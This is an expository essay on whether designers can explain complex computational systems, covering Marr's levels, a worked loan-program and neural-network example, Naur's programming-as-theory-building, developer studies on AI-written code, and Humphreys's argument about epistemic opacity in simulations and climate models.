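# Whether designers can explain how complex computational systems work

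## What it means to explain a computational system

A computational system is a computer together with the programs and data it runs. Examples include payroll systems, climate simulations and chatbots. A system's designers are, broadly, the people who specify, write, train or maintain it. They usually know how a short program works, but they often cannot say how a large simulation or a neural network arrived at a given result. Philosophers of science, software engineers and AI researchers have all asked why, and whether it matters.

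Particle detectors at the Large Hadron Collider register some 600 million collision events a second, and software discards all but about 100 of them. Physicists there have considered using neural networks for the sorting, which work faster than the older software. But the philosopher Kathleen Creel reports in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that nobody could then reconstruct why the software kept one event and discarded another. Some physicists have called the change "a nightmare".

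A much smaller system can introduce the main ideas. A bank's loan program reads an applicant's income and debt, computes margin = income − debt, and refuses the loan if the margin is below 20,000. One applicant has an income of 50,000 and debts of 35,000. Her margin is 15,000, so the program refuses her. It then stores the next applicant's margin in the same place in memory, overwriting the 15,000.

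### Specification, algorithm, code and run

Even this program can be described at several levels, and it helps to distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* lists six: intention, specification, algorithm, source code, machine code and execution.

The bank's intention is to lend to people who will pay it back. The specification turns this intention into a requirement to refuse anyone whose income exceeds their debt by less than 20,000. An algorithm is a finite series of exact steps that meets the requirement. One algorithm subtracts the debt from the income and refuses if the result is less than 20,000. Another adds 20,000 to the debt and refuses if the income is less than the sum. Both algorithms give the same answer for any given applicant, but the second does not compute the difference between income and debt.

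Source code is an algorithm written in a programming language such as Python or C. A program called a compiler translates C into machine code, the instructions a processor can carry out. Programmers can express the same algorithm in many different programs, and each program can run on many machines.

A run is one execution of the program, on particular hardware with particular input. The computer scientist Yuri Gurevich defined it as a sequence of states, where each state is a snapshot of the algorithm at work and follows from the previous one in a single step. An instruction such as "margin = income − debt" updates the state by replacing the old value of margin with a new one. Here is the loan program's run for the first applicant, followed by a second.

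| Step | Income | Debt | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read first application | 50,000 | 35,000 | none yet | none yet |
| Subtract | 50,000 | 35,000 | 15,000 | none yet |
| Compare with 20,000 | 50,000 | 35,000 | 15,000 | refuse |
| Read second application | 90,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 | none yet |
| Subtract | 90,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | none yet |

The 15,000 is a transient state, a value that exists only while the program runs. The source code contains the word "margin" but not the number, which is lost unless a programmer has arranged to save it.

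Each description also sets the standard of correctness for the one below it. If the code subtracts income from debt, it has a bug, even if the machine executes it faithfully. If the code is right and the processor gets the subtraction wrong, the machine has malfunctioned. And if someone wrote 2,000 instead of 20,000 in the specification, the bank can make loans it never wanted even though the code and the machine are both faultless. A request to explain a wrong result therefore makes sense only in light of these standards, as Angius and Tamburrini (2017) argue about what they call miscomputations in *Explaining engineered computing systems' behaviour*.

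### Marr's levels

The best-known scheme of this kind comes from David Marr, a vision researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He held in 1982 that completely understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, and he used a supermarket cash register as his example.

The top level is the computational theory, which explains what the device does and why. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition fits what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not change if the goods are rung up in a different order or paid for in two piles. Buying an item and returning it should leave the customer with the money she started with. Marr pointed out that these conditions together define addition, so they determine which operation is right without anyone having to open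 the machine.

The middle level is representation and algorithm, or how the device does its task. A cash register might use Arabic numerals and add the rightmost digits first, carrying when the sum exceeds nine. The bottom level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the cash register's transistors, and two engineers once built a machine from wooden Tinkertoys that carried out the standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe.

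Marr thought the three levels were only loosely connected, so some facts need an explanation at one level and not at another. The afterimage that follows a glance at a light bulb is explained by the physical workings of the eye. But when a line drawing of a cube seems to flip between two orientations, few people would accept an explanation that left out the two ways of seeing the cube, even though some circuit in the brain must be switching between two stable states.

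Marr's levels fit software closely but not perfectly. His top level roughly covers both the intention and the specification, and his middle level is the algorithm, but source code has no level of its own. An earlier version in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) had four levels. The extra level, between algorithm and hardware, is where the algorithm "is committed to particular mechanisms", which is closer to what programmers do when they write code. A run differs from all of these levels because it happens once, whereas even Marr's bottom level describes how a device works whenever it works. Creel, who draws on Marr, accordingly treats knowledge of the algorithm, the code and the run as three separate achievements.

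### Neural networks, weights and activations

Unlike the loan program, in which a person chose every step, a neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a list of numbers that no person chose.

The simplest is the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958. It multiplies each input by a number called its weight, adds the products, and gives one output if the sum reaches a threshold and another if it does not. If income and debt are measured in thousands, a weight of 1 on income, a weight of −1 on debt and a threshold of 20 reproduce the bank's rule exactly, and the weighted sum is the margin.

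Training finds weights from examples. Suppose the weights start at 0.5 for income and −0.2 for debt, with the threshold held at 10. For the applicant with 50 and 35, the sum is 25 − 7 = 18, which means approval, but the bank's records show that refusal was correct. A simple training rule then lowers each weight by a small fraction, such as a thousandth, of the input it multiplies. The weights become 0.45 and −0.235, and the sum falls to about 14.3, which is still above the threshold but closer to it. Thousands of such corrections, over thousands of past applicants, can bring the weights close to 0.5 and −0.5, which with a threshold of 10 are equivalent to the bank's rule.

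Larger networks need a more general method, usually some form of gradient descent, which calculates for every weight at once the direction of change that would reduce the error. People write this training procedure by hand, and like other software, it can be described at several levels of detail. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that "stochastic gradient descent" names an algorithm but leaves many details open, that its variant Adam specifies how the updates proceed, and that a Python implementation of Adam has to specify even more, including the size of the steps. Designers make these choices, and they also choose the network's layout and the training data. But they do not typically decide the final values of the weights, as the philosopher Carlos Zednik (2019) observes in *Solving the Black Box Problem*.

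After training, the weights stay fixed and are the same for every applicant. They are stored in a file that anyone with access can open, much like source code. The activations are the numbers that the network computes for each input. They are transient states, like the margin, because the next input's activations replace them.

Most networks place further units, or hidden units, between the inputs and the output. Each takes a weighted sum, adds a constant that training has also set, and replaces any negative result with zero. Here is a network with two hidden units, A and B, again in thousands:

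A = 2 × income + debt − 10

B = income + 2 × debt + 10

The output unit refuses the loan if A is smaller than B. For the refused applicant, A is 125 and B is 130, so the network refuses her too. It makes the same decision as the bank's program for every applicant, because A − B equals income − debt − 20. (At very low incomes A can drop to zero, but B is always at least 10, so the network still correctly refuses.) Yet neither hidden unit holds the margin of 15, and the limit of 20 is not among the network's constants. A person who knew to subtract B from A and add 20 could recover the margin, but inspecting the units one at a time would not reveal it. The weights in this network are round numbers chosen to keep it simple; training would more likely produce weights like 1.93 and −0.87, spread over more units, with a few wrong decisions near the limit.

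Geiger and colleagues work through an example of the same kind. Their small network has four inputs, each 0 or 1, and carries out a program with a variable for whether the first two inputs match. Two hidden units together represent that variable. One holds the first input minus the second, and the other holds the second minus the first, with negatives set to zero, so the two units are equal exactly when the inputs match. Neither unit is enough alone, because each is also zero in one of the cases where the inputs differ. Another row of four hidden units corresponds to nothing in the program.

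On their account, the program still explains the network as long as changing the pair of units has the same effect as changing the program's variable. The loan network passes that kind of test here, since raising A from 125 to 135 turns the refusal into an approval, just as raising the margin from 15 to 25 would. How much freedom an investigator should have in grouping units this way is a harder question, which Geiger and colleagues treat as open.

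### Three requests for explanation

People who ask for an explanation of a system may want to know what it is for, how it works in general, or why it gave a particular output. The loan program is meant to keep the bank from lending to people who will not repay. It works by subtracting debt from income and comparing the result with 20,000. It refused this applicant because her income minus her debt was 15,000.

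Explaining how a system works in general is different from explaining what it did on one occasion. Suppose the applicant owed 3,500 and a clerk typed 35,000. The program's purpose and general workings are unchanged, but a typing error now explains her refusal. Conversely, a full record of what a network did on one occasion may not explain how it works in general. Creel points out that someone with the weights and the input could trace every unit's response through a small network and so predict its output, but still not understand why the network classifies successfully or how much each unit contributed.

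The explanation needed also depends on who is asking. Zednik, who also uses a loan system as his example, matches Marr's levels to the people around it. A teller needs to know what the system does, for instance that it returns a risk value of 0.794. The applicant and the regulator want to know why, which for Zednik depends on what the numbers represent in the world and whether the system has come to associate a foreign birthplace with risk. Engineers mostly ask how the system works and where in the machine each operation takes place, because they have to repair it. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, similarly distinguishes not knowing how a model operates from not knowing how it relates to the world. A programmer could understand every step of the loan program without knowing whether a margin of 20,000 predicts repayment.

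Explanations of how something works are often mechanistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition, on which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for it. In the loan program, the parts are the stored values and the instructions, the activities are subtracting and comparing, and the organisation is that the subtraction comes first and its result is used in the comparison. If the order were reversed, the program would compare the previous applicant's margin. Some older definitions required a mechanism to work regularly. The minimal definition omits that condition to include mechanisms that work only once, so a single run can have a mechanistic explanation too.

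### What skilled insiders can explain

Outsiders often fail to understand a system for reasons that have little to do with how it works. In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of computing, distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning. The first is secrecy, since the bank may refuse to publish its limit of 20,000. The second is lack of technical skill, since most applicants cannot read code. The third is the scale and complexity of the systems themselves, particularly the mismatch between mathematical optimisation over many variables and the way people reason.

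Secrecy and lack of skill matter a lot to the refused applicant, but both have familiar remedies. A court can order the bank to disclose its code, and an expert can read it for her. Neither remedy helps an engineer who has the code, the weights and the training to read them, but still does not know everything about the process that is relevant to its result. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls this condition epistemic opacity. Creel also sets secrecy and lack of skill aside for this reason and concentrates on skilled and knowledgeable people.

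There are three questions to ask. The first is whether designers can explain how the systems they built produce their results. The second is which components an explanation has to include, when the same decision can come from a named variable, a pair of unnamed units, or an algorithm that never computes a margin. The third is what to do about states like the applicant's 15,000, which determined the outcome but left no record.

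## What programmers know about the software they wrote

Computer scientists have doubted almost since the first computers that people can explain what a program does just because they wrote its instructions. They first raised this doubt about machines that learn, and soon about ordinary software too.

### Early doubts

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it, since programming an adult mind would take too long. He expected the machine's teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer wants a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment, but can get it only with a struggle.

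The mathematician Norbert Wiener worried more about how long it takes people to understand their machines. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) discusses IBM's checkers-playing program, which could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. A program of this kind scores each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and freedom to move, and adjusts the weights after reviewing past games. Wiener allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but argued that this can happen too late. For example, a bottle factory owner who programs his factory for maximum output may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

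Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, a machine produces only what people have put into it, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

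Samuel's reply explains where the program's goals came from, but Wiener was asking whether the programmer could follow what it did. Samuel could explain how the program adjusted its weights, because he wrote the procedure. That doesn't mean he knew why it ranked one move above another after hundreds of adjustments. If he had foreseen all its best moves, it would have had trouble beating him.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extended the worry to programs that do not learn. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) gives as examples the Pentagon's war games and the systems that selected targets in Vietnam. Teams of programmers built these systems over many years, and most of the original programmers had left or moved on to other work by the time the systems came into use. From then on, Weizenbaum wrote, no single person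 or small team could understand them. Decisions rested on rules that nobody knew explicitly, and nobody could safely change them because any substantial change was likely to stop the system working.

He didn't think all large programs were like this. Mathlab, a program that did applied mathematics, rested on explicit theories. Unless the program had a bug, a user who disagreed with one of its answers was disagreeing with the mathematics behind it, which he could look up. The military systems were patchworks of techniques with no underlying theory to consult.

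Weizenbaum returned to the subject in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, where he called large AI programs incomprehensible. *What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture that covers his argument, uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Someone may know how Deep Blue works without knowing the reason for a particular move against Garry Kasparov. But the book also has a more hopeful passage, which Weizenbaum's grandchild Natalie, also a programmer, quotes. In it, he rejects the idea that people can program only what they already understand thoroughly. He thought programming was like writing, in that people often do it "in order to come to understand".

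Whether a program is comprehensible, and what explanation it needs, depends on who is trying to understand it. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, Rosenberg (1980) gave the example of an airline reservation system, which may be perfectly clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it.

### Programming as theory building

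The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers gain by writing a program, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

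His main example is a compiler. Group A had written one that worked very well. Group B then had to write a compiler for a slightly extended version of the same language, on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's. Group B received the full annotated program text and a good deal of written discussion of the design, and could ask group A for advice.

Group B worked out how to add the extensions and sent its proposals to group A for review. In several major cases, group B had not used facilities that were built into the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. It had instead added patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw this instantly and could suggest simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without any guidance from group A. About ten years later,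 the original structure was still visible, but the many additions around it had made it ineffective.

Naur thought the members of group A could do three things that the documents had not enabled group B to do. They could relate each part of the program to the part of the world it dealt with, explain why each part was the way it was, and see how a new demand resembled something the program already did. Suppose the bank from the earlier example decides to count a spouse's earnings in loan applications. The programmer should simply add them to "income" only if that word was supposed to mean what the applicant can draw on to repay the loan, rather than what she earns. The existing code only subtracts debt from income, so it is compatible with both meanings.

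One objection is that anyone can read the code. The code, the machine and the input together determine what the program will do, so a patient reader can work it out without the author's help. Tests also help, because each one records a result that somebody expected. Code and tests may even be better evidence than the author, who may have forgotten what she wrote or remember an earlier version.

This is a good objection about the program's behaviour. But a reader who knows that the loan program refuses everyone with a margin below 20,000 still doesn't know whether the limit came from a regulation, a study of past defaults or a manager's guess. A test that checks for a refusal at 15,000 would look the same in all three cases. The program's author could write the reason down, but Naur argues that no document can cover every future change, because programmers have to recognise similarities that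 nobody can reduce to criteria, just as nobody can do so for recognising a face or a tune.

Naur's evidence makes it plausible that good documentation is often not enough, but doesn't show that it never could be. He relied on his own experience and that of people he knew, and group B did finish its compiler, though with help. He called a program dead once the team that held its theory had broken up, and he wrote that rebuilding the theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". But a few lines later he described the attempt as costly and likely to produce a theory different from the original, which is easier to believe. His comparison with faces is also less convincing now that computers recognise faces with weights stored in a file, because this shows that a file can hold an ability of this kind even if nobody can state the criteria.

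Naur's other case is more about explaining particular results. A company sold a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production, and adapted it for each customer. The company's own fault-finders had worked on the system full time for years, since it was being designed. They diagnosed faults almost entirely from what they knew and from the annotated program text, and they couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran the system at particular sites had full documentation and guidance from the company, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the fault-finders solved easily. The fault-finders used the program text too, but they were much better at knowing where to look in it.

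### Which questions programmers find hard

In *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams* (2007), Ko, DeLine and Venolia observed 17 developers at a large software company in 90-minute sessions and sorted what the developers wanted to know into 21 types. Developers most often had to put off finding out why someone had written code in a particular way, what a program was supposed to do, and what had caused a particular program state. Often the only person who knew was a colleague who wasn't available.

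For *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code* (2010), LaToza and Myers asked 179 professional developers to list difficult questions they had recently asked about code. They received 371 responses, which they reduced to 94 distinct questions. The most common kinds concerned intent and rationale, much as Naur would have predicted. Others were about specific situations, such as what the code does when an error occurs. Because the survey asked only for hard questions, it can't show how often developers can easily answer their questions about code, or how often they eventually answer the hard ones.

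*Measuring Program Comprehension* (Xia et al., 2017) found that professional developers spent about 58 per cent of their working time on understanding programs. The study used software to log what 78 developers on seven projects did at their computers, for a total of 3,148 working hours. Much of the code they read was presumably written by other people, and time spent reading doesn't measure how much they understood. But developers who already knew the whole program would be unlikely to need more than half their working time to understand it.

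Goedecke, in *Nobody knows how large software products work*, describes the same thing from inside large technology companies. He says only a handful of people can tell whether a certain type of user has access to a certain feature, and sometimes nobody can. He mostly blames features that affect all the others. Once a company lets customers run the product on their own servers, or lets organisations set their own policies, engineers have to account for that in everything they build afterwards. Some of the product's behaviour comes from combinations of default settings that nobody consciously chose, so the people who document it are finding out how it works for the first time.

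When nobody knows the answer, an engineer reads the code, tries out the product, or temporarily changes the code to see what happens. This usually works, though the next change to the product may make the answer out of date. Goedecke is one engineer and gives no figures, but his account suggests that programmers can find out most of what they don't know about their software, one question at a time, if somebody is willing to pay for the investigation.

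### Bucciarelli's telephone

Louis Bucciarelli, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, once heard a sociologist complain at a conference that fewer than 20 per cent of Americans know how their telephone works. In *Designing Engineers* (1994), quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Nobody knows how the whole system works*, Bucciarelli recalls wondering whether he knew himself. He could picture a diaphragm vibrating and driving a coil through a magnetic field. But he wondered whether the sociologist knew how the network routes long-distance calls, how echo-suppression algorithms work, how rival companies can use the same network at once, or what repair people do when they climb a telephone pole. He ended up asking whether anyone knows how their telephone works.

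Software has at least as many layers. Surfing Complexity describes what happens when someone types an address into a web browser, from the signal the enter key sends to the operating system, through the way the laptop's Wi-Fi encodes data in radio waves, down to the transistors in the chip. The engineer Brendan Gregg used to ask job candidates deeper and deeper questions about their own specialty to see whether they would admit it when they ran out of answers, as he assumed they all would.

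People may be able to explain what a system does even if nobody understands the whole system. If a call dropped because a tree fell on the line, the person who repairs the line can explain the dropped call without knowing anything about echo suppression. When an explanation involves several parts of the system, several people can put it together even if none of them could have given it alone.

A commenter on the same post gives an example from 1977, when he was on a team building an all-digital telephone switch at the Canadian laboratory BNR. The programmers had tried and failed to fit a century of analogue telephone engineering into a neat set of abstractions. The company then lent them George, a veteran telephone engineer. The programmers knew the code but not the telephone equipment, so all day long they came to his office, described two pieces of equipment and the signals passing between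 them, and asked what would happen next. George thought about it, or looked in his binders, and told them.

Simon Wardley, who writes on business strategy, similarly argues in the comments that an executive who never looks at code depends on a chain of people who do. The chief technology officer can read it, the engineering managers used to write it, and senior developers review the work of junior ones. Someone in the chain understands the code, or could recover that understanding with some effort.

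A chain like this is good at explaining how things work in general, but explaining a single event is harder. Suppose the bank's website team starts asking applicants for their monthly income instead of their annual income, without telling the team that maintains the loan program. An applicant who earns 90,000 a year and owes 30,000 should pass easily, with a margin of 60,000. But the program receives an income of 7,500, computes a margin of −22,500, and rejects her. Each team can describe its own part correctly and will find no fault in it.

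To explain this refusal, the teams need a record of the 7,500, or at least of what the applicant typed and which version of each program was running that day. Without such a record, they can only say what usually happens. They also need a precise statement of what the loan program expects from the website, because the error is a mismatch between the two. Someone must also be able to question both teams and notice that their answers conflict, which may take longer if the person who changed the website has left.

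In practice, people mostly don't check. Langdon Winner, a political theorist whom Rosenberg quotes, observed that members of a technological society have to take it on faith that other specialists know what they are doing and that the whole fits together. That faith may be justified, but if everyone assumes that someone else understands the system, it's possible that nobody does, and they may not find out until something goes wrong.

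### When AI writes the code

Wardley fears that AI is leading to software that nobody understands. He concedes that developers have always relied on libraries and compilers whose workings they didn't know, but other people knew them. When developers accept generated code without understanding it, nobody else understands it either. In Naur's terms, such a program would be dead from the start, even if it ran perfectly well, because no team would ever have held its theory.

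How well programmers know their software depends partly on what they learn when AI writes the code. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 people, most of whom had been coding for at least seven years. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, which they hadn't used before. One task was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could produce complete and correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI, covering its concepts, what pieces of code do, and finding errors.

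The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work. The gap was widest on the questions about errors. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some participants spent so long writing to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them on their own.

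How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use from screen recordings. Average quiz scores were between 24 and 39 per cent for three of them, which included handing over the whole task. They were between 65 and 86 per cent for the other three, in which people asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions. The best scores came from people who had the assistant generate code and then worked to understand it. But only a few people followed each pattern, and they chose it themselves, so the more curious or capable participants may simply have used the assistant differently.

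The experiment has other limits. It measured what people learned about a library in about half an hour, not whether they could explain the programs they had just submitted. GPT-4o is also far behind the systems developers use now, which can take on much larger tasks and leave a person with much more unfamiliar code to read.

Later research points the same way but is not conclusive. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI improves immediate performance while leaving people's unaided ability flat or lower. It also notes that the effects vary greatly with how the interaction works, and that nobody has yet measured them across the workforce. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used ChatGPT regarded 45 per cent of the code they handed in as their own, compared with 81 per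 cent for students who had worked without AI. Eleven of the 29 ChatGPT users would have named it as co-author or main author. This sense of ownership may be connected to understanding the code, though the two are different. Developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) valued writing code themselves partly because knowing it deeply lets them fix problems faster once it is in use.

AI may also be changing what junior developers learn from senior ones. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports that 12 of the 13 junior developers interviewed no longer took questions about syntax or choice of library to senior colleagues, because AI answered them. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and architecture. These are close to what Naur meant by the theory of a program, so seniors still appear to pass that theory on, at least where there are seniors with time to answer.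 They may have less time to do so. Xu (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, found that after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, software projects' core developers reviewed 6.5 per cent more code and produced 19 per cent less of their own. Reviewing means that a person still reads the code, but in Naur's view it is a poorer way to acquire a theory of the program than writing it.

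However, AI can explain code as well as write it. An engineer who inherits an unfamiliar program can ask an AI questions about it instead of waiting for an absent colleague. Practitioners surveyed for *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) reported productivity gains mainly in generating and understanding code, although some found that AI tools had made problems harder to debug. AI also gives developers a reason to write down what they know. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft and found that they were recording their tacit knowledge as context and standards to guide the AI's work. Naur would have doubted that they could record all of it, but even a partial record will presumably help the next team.

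Wardley objects that the explanations are only plausible-sounding stories about code that already exists. This applies more strongly to some explanations than to others. If an AI system reports that the loan program refuses applicants with a margin below 20,000, an engineer can check by reading the line or by running the program with a margin of 19,999. If it adds that the limit reflects the bank's past losses, she can't confirm that from the code. She needs a document or someone at the bank who knows where the number came from, and if an AI system picked 20,000 because it is a common sort of limit, there may be no such person.

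## The argument that some computation cannot be understood

Programmers can usually find out what they don't know about ordinary software if somebody pays them to investigate. Paul Humphreys argued that people could not learn everything that matters about how some other computations produce their results, however much they investigated. He was thinking mainly of scientific simulations, such as programs that forecast the weather or calculate the energy levels of a molecule.

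Humphreys made the argument in his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves* and again in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008), a reply to the philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss. Frigg and Reiss thought simulations raised hardly any new philosophical problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, that was the consensus among philosophers who approached simulation as a kind of modelling. Humphreys replied that philosophers had always treated science as something people carry out and understand, and that computers now do parts of it that no person can follow.

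### Humphreys's two definitions

A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are the parts or steps that someone must know about to explain or justify the result. It is essentially epistemically opaque to her if and only if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all.

A single unknown element is enough to make a process opaque. If the limit of 20,000 is the only thing a teller doesn't know about the loan program, the program is opaque to her until somebody tells her the limit. Essential opacity cannot be removed this way. Humphreys writes of a "cognitive agent" rather than a person, so a process could be essentially opaque to human beings but not to some other kind of mind or machine.

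The 2004 book had only the first definition. Humphreys added the second because he came to think it useful to distinguish a weaker sense of opacity from a stronger one. In a passage of the book that Creel quotes, he also wrote that transparency requires people to be able to break a process into steps, "each of which is methodologically acceptable both individually and in combination with others". The later definition requires only that they know the relevant elements, though Creel thinks the two accounts are equivalent.

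Humphreys gave no general test for which elements are relevant. He thought relevance depended on the kind of process, and sometimes on the person. One mathematician may need a step of a proof before she accepts the theorem, while another finds the same step too trivial to mention.

### The argument and its premises

Humphreys didn't number his premises, but the two works together contain roughly this argument:

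1. The result of a simulation depends on a computational process, and the steps of that process are epistemically relevant.
2. The steps are so many, so fast and so complex that no person or group can examine and justify all of them in practice.
3. What counts is what people can do in practice, not what they could do with unlimited time.
4. So most simulations are essentially opaque to human beings.
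5. Scientists cannot give up simulations, because they often have no other way to apply their theories.
6. So scientists must give up insisting on transparency.

Humphreys concluded in the 2004 book that "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science". He recommended instead improving simulations by trial and error and treating the connection between a model and its solutions as a black box.

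Nobody can check every step of a large simulation. Someone who checked one step a second for 80 years, without sleeping, would check about 2.5 billion steps. A processor that runs at a billion steps a second carries out that many in 2.5 seconds. If all eight billion people on Earth checked steps at that rate for 80 years, they would check about 2 × 10¹⁹, which a supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would carry out in 20 seconds.

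Humphreys also had good reasons for asking what people can do in practice. A weather model that took a million years to run would be useless for forecasting, even though it would produce a forecast in principle. Scientists often need simulations. Chemists can calculate energy levels directly from quantum mechanics only for the smallest molecules. For the rest they use approximations, which they choose partly based on what a computer can finish. Humphreys accepted that if mathematicians found formulas to replace such calculations, the opacity would disappear.

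It is less clear that every step is relevant. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) gives the example of a half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits. Someone who already knows how it works doesn't have to check it each time the computer uses it. But small details sometimes matter. *Software Intensive Science* (Symons and Horner, 2014) describes nbody6, a widely used program that simulates the gravitational pull between many bodies. Its roughly 30,000 lines contain about 10,000 operations that mix different types of numbers, such as a more precise number and a less precise one. Removing this mixing changed the program's results, so anyone who simply trusted its arithmetic had missed something relevant.

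The step from essential opacity to giving up on transparency is even weaker. A person who can't know everything relevant about a process may still know a lot, including what explains a particular result. Creel therefore thinks it premature to abandon transparency and argues that people should look for the kind their task requires.

### Following a computation step by step

Humphreys often described computations as opaque because they run too fast for people to follow. Creel objects that speed is irrelevant. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. The loan program, for example, decides in a fraction of a second, but anyone can go through a record of its steps at their own pace.

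Speed matters to people who have to act before they can look at the record. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser 2026) therefore defines opacity by whether the responsible person can survey the steps in time. A bank officer who has to sign a refusal within a minute may be unable to survey them, even if an auditor could reconstruct the whole decision the following week.

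Humphreys himself suggested in 2004 that a process would become transparent if someone slowed it down until a person could examine each step. Creel objects that this could take more than a lifetime for a long program, and that even a person who finished might not understand the program, just as tracing every unit of a small neural network may not explain why it works.

Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who makes a similar point about a glass of water. A computer that followed every molecule would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody would know where in it to look for turbulence or temperature. A physicist needs those concepts to explain why the water is swirling, and can't get them from a longer list of molecular positions. So Humphreys's ideal of transparency looks doubtful as well as unattainable, at least if the relevant elements are individual steps.

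### Climate models and kludges

A climate model combines sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land with simplified formulas for processes too small to simulate directly, such as cloud formation. In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argue that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to say how much each sub-model contributes to the whole model's successes and failures. They call the ability to do this "analytic understanding". O'Loughlin (2023) sets out their reasons in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*.

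One difficulty in understanding climate models is their "fuzzy modularity". Their sub-models exchange values throughout the simulation instead of computing separate results that the program combines at the end. A change to the clouds therefore affects the oceans, which in turn affect the clouds. Modellers also build and test each new sub-model against the existing ones, so the sub-models are not designed independently either.

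Another reason is that programs contain kludges, local fixes that work but have no principled justification. If the ice in a simulation melts too early, for example, a modeller might add a correction factor that gives the right dates, without knowing what was wrong. The fix suits the current version of the model and may not suit a later one. It can also be hard to remove, because people build other parts that rely on it. Lenhard and Winsberg call this generative entrenchment, a term they take from the philosopher William Wimsatt.

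Suppose that a new cloud sub-model alone warms the simulated planet by 1 degree, a new vegetation sub-model alone makes no difference, and the two together warm it by 3 degrees. Two of the 3 degrees come from the interaction between the changes, and no experiment can divide them between clouds and vegetation. Modellers can learn everything about how the two changes affect the temperature from four runs, with neither change, with each one alone and with both. Sometimes, then, people can't say how much each sub-model contributed because the question has no single answer, even when they have all the relevant information.

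With 20 such changes, though, there are over a million combinations, and modellers can't run a large climate model that many times. Lenhard and Winsberg point to the projects in which modellers from many institutions ran their models on the same tasks, partly to trace errors to particular sub-models. By their account, the first of these projects had only limited success in tracing errors this way, and the aim had almost disappeared from the plans for a later one.

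O'Loughlin has several objections. Lenhard and Winsberg admit that the modellers tracked down some errors, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that doing so is impossible. They also don't make clear what would count as success, since a sceptic can always ask whether another sub-model contributed to the error. And their examples compare dozens of models from different institutions, so the comparison itself may have caused much of the difficulty.

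He also describes how scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States found that their model's surface temperatures were too high when they gave it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and concluded that the main cause was the part that produces clouds, which responds to particles in the air. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, list many other successes of this kind. They agree that fuzzy modularity limits what modellers can trace, but say that understanding of a model's components comes in degrees. On this evidence, analytic understanding of climate models is difficult and takes a lot of work, but it is possible.

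### Counting the paths through a program

Symons and Horner support the argument in a different way, which applies to tidy programs as well as tangled ones. A path is one possible route through a program's instructions. Each two-way branch, such as "if the margin is below 20,000, refuse, otherwise approve", doubles the number of paths if the branches are independent. Symons and Horner estimate that typical software has one such branch for every ten lines.

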